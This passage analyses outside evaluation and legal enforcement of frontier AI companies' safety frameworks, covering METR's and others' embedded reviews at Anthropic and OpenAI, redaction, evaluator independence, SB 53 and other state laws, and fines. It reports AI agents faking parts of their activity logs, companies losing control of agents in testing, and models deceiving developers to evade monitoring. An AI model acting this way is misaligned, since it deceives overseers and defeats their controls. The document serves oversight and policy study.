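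### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has written reviews of several of Anthropic's risk reports, starting with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The reviewers get information that the public does not. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had given them five passages missing from the public version of an earlier report, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

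In the most critical review so far, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the report.

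Checking only that a report was published would have missed this problem. The review also came out in May, too late to affect the decision to release the model.

The August report shows how redaction can change what readers conclude. Publicly, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level that mattered for its threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private version put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may have been Anthropic's honest best guess, but it hid how close the decision was, which only a reviewer with the private version could have known.

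METR published that review on 5 November, almost four months after the 15 July date of the models it covered. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had crossed the threshold. The review may have influenced that disclosure, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A model can do harm inside the company long before customers get it, as in the Hugging Face incident. The risk also depends on company procedures that a test of the model alone can't measure, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model.

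METR tried a broader approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. After the incident in July, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators access similar to an employee's.

#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving this access. The company gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive information but can't veto METR's conclusions.

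METR had already been working at Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the study and held about fifteen interviews. The team saw internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected.

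METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence was redacted, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

That right helps readers see where they have to rely on METR's judgement, but it doesn't let them check that judgement. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. That range is wide enough that another expert who saw the redacted evidence might reasonably disagree.

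#### Four groups at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Their tasks and terms differ:

| Group | What it examines | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
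| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and their raw reasoning | Can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions, training records and monitoring records from that run | The first phase focuses on that one run |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working within OpenAI | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

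Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides any request for more access. It can ask for redactions of private information before publication. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings, including those on internal models, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee.

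The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident was unreleased. If Transluce found a similar problem in another internal model, the board committee would learn of it, but the public wouldn't find out from Transluce's report.

Apollo has comparable rights to explain its limits, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency" rights and treats as an essential part of the agreement. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

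Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and OpenAI's choice of partners, but thought it fell short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

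NPR also reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The rule may protect secrets, but it would discourage an employee from reporting a skipped test. By contrast, people harmed by a World Bank project can complain directly to the bank's Inspection Panel.

The four assessments may show whether OpenAI's tests find bad behaviour and whether its monitors work, which bears on two or three of the five claims, but none is a full compliance review. Evaluators who study one training run or a few models can't establish that OpenAI tested every model its framework covers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included checking "adherence to safety practices and commitments" in the job of embedded evaluators. But METR's first large study at Anthropic was about the speed of research,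 so it mainly helps to test whether Anthropic chose the right tier.

### Can evaluators be independent?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and the bank can't send them home.

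METR has some protection against financial pressure because it relies on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. However, it uses large amounts of free computing credit from these companies. Transluce is also taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire looks less protected. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

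METR's record is better than you would expect from Gyges's argument. It publicly rejected the evidence in one Anthropic report and questioned the threshold decision in another. But both times it agreed that the risk was low, so Anthropic could accept the criticism without delaying a product. The arrangement would face a much harder test if an evaluator found that a company must hold back its best model, and the company could respond by narrowing the evaluator's access next time.

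### Cost, secrets and the shortage of reviewers

Close reviews take a lot of skilled work. METR's study at Anthropic used

2.5 people × 11 weeks = 27.5 weeks

or a little over half a year of one person's time, to examine one question at one company. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, their pilot will take two person-years. An AI company could easily afford this, but evaluators who refuse payment have to raise the money elsewhere. That protects their independence and limits how many reviews they can do. An independent fund that collected fees from all the companies and chose the reviewers could ease the problem.

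More money can't quickly increase the number of experienced evaluators, however. METR lists about 25 technical staff outside its leadership and now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Using the same few groups everywhere makes companies easier to compare, but it also spreads any blind spots across the industry. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

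Each outside group with access to a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March of that year attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and that in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. To limit the damage a leak could do, it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses code names for unreleased models (METR, 2026). Evaluators can reduce the risk further by working on the company's premises and equipment, but this gives the company more control over them.

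Companies also want to keep information from their rivals. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's study by saying that the details could show other laboratories how to speed up, though he conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. His argument is reasonable for training methods. It is much weaker for the facts needed to check whether a company kept its commitment, because a competitor would learn almost nothing from details such as when a test took place or when a filter started running.

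### Is it too early to verify anything?

Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that verification should come first. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure the risk. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then form their own views and judge how well the investigators had done their work. Companies could also learn from one another's methods, which they can seldom share privately.

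Cotra's objection applies mainly to whether tests reveal a model's full ability and whether the results justify its tier. A company could satisfy an auditor on both points with methods that later turn out to be poor. The objection doesn't apply to a list of models, a test date or a record that a safeguard was switched off, so auditors could start checking those now while researchers work out how to measure the rest.

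## What can the law do when an AI company breaks its own framework?

California can fine a large AI company up to $1 million each time it breaks its own safety framework, and New York and Illinois will be able to fine repeat offenders up to $3 million. But these laws let the company write the framework and weaken it later, and the fines are small compared with the cost of delaying a major release. So far, governments have relied more on older powers. California sued OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the US Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market.

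### What the laws require

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law, sets out what such a company must do:

- It must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using its own models internally.
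- It must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model.
- It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its risks or about whether it follows its framework. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

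The law also protects whistleblowers. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a company can't have rules that stop certain employees from reporting a danger to the public or a violation of the law.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's law closely. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance, and companies that don't sign it must still obey the Act. Those that sign promise to write a framework, follow it and send it to the European Commission's AI Office.

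| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from January 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Signatories promise not to retaliate |
| Outside checks | None required | None required | Yearly audit from 2028 | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
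| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California can fine a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) points out that New York left out the whistleblower protections. Illinois will not require companies to publish and follow a framework until January 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

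Illinois is the first state to require audits, which will check whether a company follows its framework. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the company must publish a summary and a redacted report, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains. An August 2025 draft of California's SB 53, outlined by Stanford Law School (2025), still had a section on independent audits, but the legislature dropped the section before passing the bill.

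In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for verification organizations and the other requires a public registry of auditors by 2029. These laws regulate who may do an audit, but SB 53 as enacted doesn't require an AI company to hire an auditor.

### What California has done so far

The Midas Project made the first known complaint under SB 53, over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without full safeguards against misalignment. Fortune (2026) reported that the case could set a precedent and expose OpenAI to millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". No fine or court ruling appears to have followed by early December. Only the attorney general can seek a fine, so the Midas Project couldn't pursue one in court itself.

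OpenAI argued in its defence that its framework was ambiguous. The law's good-faith exception might not help, because it covers misleading statements and doesn't mention a failure to follow the framework. If a court accepted the critics' interpretation, OpenAI could be liable even if it had sincerely believed its own. A court might still set a low fine, since the amount depends on how severe the violation was.

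The July attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in the reporting rules. At a legislative hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why it might not. All three state laws define four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires all of the following:

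1. The model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring.
2. It does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
3. The way it does so shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition would be the hardest to meet. The evidence of deception later grew stronger when METR reported that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But a company may have to investigate for weeks before it knows whether all three conditions apply, and an early report is meant to let the government follow that investigation. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

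California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. On 16 November the state sued. The heading of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and obstructed the investigation. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

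Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the state wins, an order to give up profits could cost OpenAI far more than an SB 53 fine, because the amount would rise with the company's profits from those practices.

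Private groups are trying the same approach. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed that month, asks a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

### The company writes the rule

SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A company must describe how it handles each topic, but it decides how strict to be. The state can fine a company for breaking a promise but not for making a weak one, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

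Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher calls the compliance framework significantly thinner and says it defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor checking compliance with that framework would therefore probably find that Anthropic had followed it.

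When Anthropic announced the framework in December 2025, it instead presented the document as an account of how it assesses and reduces risks from cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, based largely on practices it had followed for years. It said its voluntary policy would continue to set out what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law.

There is a reasonable case for having two documents, since Anthropic might stop publishing ambitious goals if the state could fine it for missing any of them. But the critics are right that Anthropic can drop a commitment in its voluntary policy without breaching the framework it wrote for SB 53. It did so in February 2026, when it dropped its general duty to pause. The law still applies to the voluntary policy in part, because it bars Anthropic from making materially misleading statements in any document about how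 it manages catastrophic risk.

A company can also change its legal framework easily. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need approval, and the justification doesn't have to persuade anyone. On its face, this rule would let a company delete a numerical limit, as xAI did in June 2026, and explain the deletion a few weeks later.

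### The fine and the cost of delay

Suppose that a company earns $20 billion a year, close to the rate Gallagher cites for Anthropic in early 2026. Assume that a new model would raise revenue by 5%, that half of the extra revenue would be profit, and that the company would never recover sales lost during a delay. Delaying the model by a week would then cost

$20 billion / 52 × 0.05 × 0.5 = $9.6 million

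which is almost ten times California's maximum fine for one violation. The fine would exceed the cost of delay only if the new model raised revenue by less than about 0.5%. SB 53's penalty section doesn't explain how to count violations. Even if a court counted every day of an improper release separately, the maximum for a week would be $7 million.

The maximum European fine is large enough to change the result. At 3% of turnover, it would be $600 million, equal to the cost of 62 weeks of delay on the same assumptions.

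This rough estimate leaves out lawsuits and lost customers, which might worry a company more than the fine. It also leaves out the chance that nobody detects the breach, and how far a company might fall behind rivals while it waits. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so the incentive to skip them can be strong.

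### Should the law set the standards?

A legislature could require every framework to contain certain tests, safeguards and conditions for stopping, so that companies could no longer satisfy the law with a vague document. According to Gallagher's summary, Dean Ball thinks SB 53's looseness is arguably a strength, because AI is changing too fast for policymakers to know the best standards and people with technical knowledge should lead.

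Recent events support part of that argument. The legislature wrote a detailed definition of a critical incident, and within a year that definition apparently failed to cover the first major incident. In 2025, OpenAI itself had not worked out its safeguards for a Critical model, so legislators could hardly have specified them. But loose requirements also caused trouble, because they let companies decide how much they would have to do.

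Giving an agency power to write and update detailed rules would partly avoid both problems. Arnold and Llerena recommend this for incident reporting. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to certain definitions each year. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). A future governor could withdraw such an order more easily than the legislature could repeal a law.

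Stricter rules could also protect large companies from competition. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that extra staff, technology and committees would burden smaller developers most. Stricter rules could avoid much of this problem by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue from the most expensive duties, as SB 53 already does, but a small company could also build a dangerous model.

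Gallagher suggests copying financial accounting in the United States, where a private board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses competing private bodies to develop ways to achieve them.

WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists California, Connecticut and Virginia as states with laws on independent verification organizations, although DLA Piper says Virginia's law calls for a study of the idea. DLA Piper also describes a federal proposal under which the government would license these organizations and large AI developers would hire them.

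Competing private bodies might attract customers by being lenient, especially if the companies they assess choose and pay them. The manufacturer of the PIP breast implants also paid its assessor. Researchers also still disagree about how to measure what a model can do, whereas accountants have had decades to agree on how to measure profit. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed California's audit laws for a related reason, arguing that they would create a separate state system while national and international standards were still developing.

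### Notice before a commitment weakens

Lawmakers could require companies to give public notice before weakening a commitment. With a 30-day notice period, the change Anthropic made to its security standard on 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 13 June. Anthropic would have had to either meet the old standard when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May or delay the release by about three weeks.

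Advance notice would give employees, customers and regulators time to object, and it would expose changes a company makes because it is about to miss a standard. But someone would have to decide which changes weaken the framework. When Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, one part became easier to cross and another harder. A waiting period could also delay useful corrections, and it would give companies another reason to promise little at the start.

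### Government control over release

The US government showed in 2026 that it could remove a model from the market quickly. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). On the assumptions above, a 19-day withdrawal of a model that brings in 5% of revenue would cost about $26 million. Forced withdrawal is a much stronger threat than a state fine, and it takes effect immediately.

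But export controls don't depend on whether a company has followed its own framework, so a company that did could lose its product just as easily as one that didn't. Outsiders also know little about how officials make such decisions. A June executive order called for a voluntary arrangement in which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement. A president could use such a power to reward friendly companies or punish critics, and outsiders couldn't easily tell.

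Controlling a model's release also does not address dangers inside the company. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but that could not prevent the Hugging Face attack, which began during an internal test. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, and wants the law to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents.

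### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress has not overridden the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the states can keep enforcing theirs unless a court or Congress stops them.

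In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the proposal contained no federal requirement for safety frameworks, outside verification or minimum standards. If Congress adopted it as written and it overrode SB 53, an American AI company could break its own framework without facing the fines states have created. In September, AI executives met Trump and endorsed an approach that favours self-regulation, according to WilmerHale. OpenAI had called that month for mandatory national safety requirements.

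A federal law could replace the state laws without removing their protections. California can already accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. Illinois can do the same for reporting, risk reduction and audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but Trump would still have to sign it.
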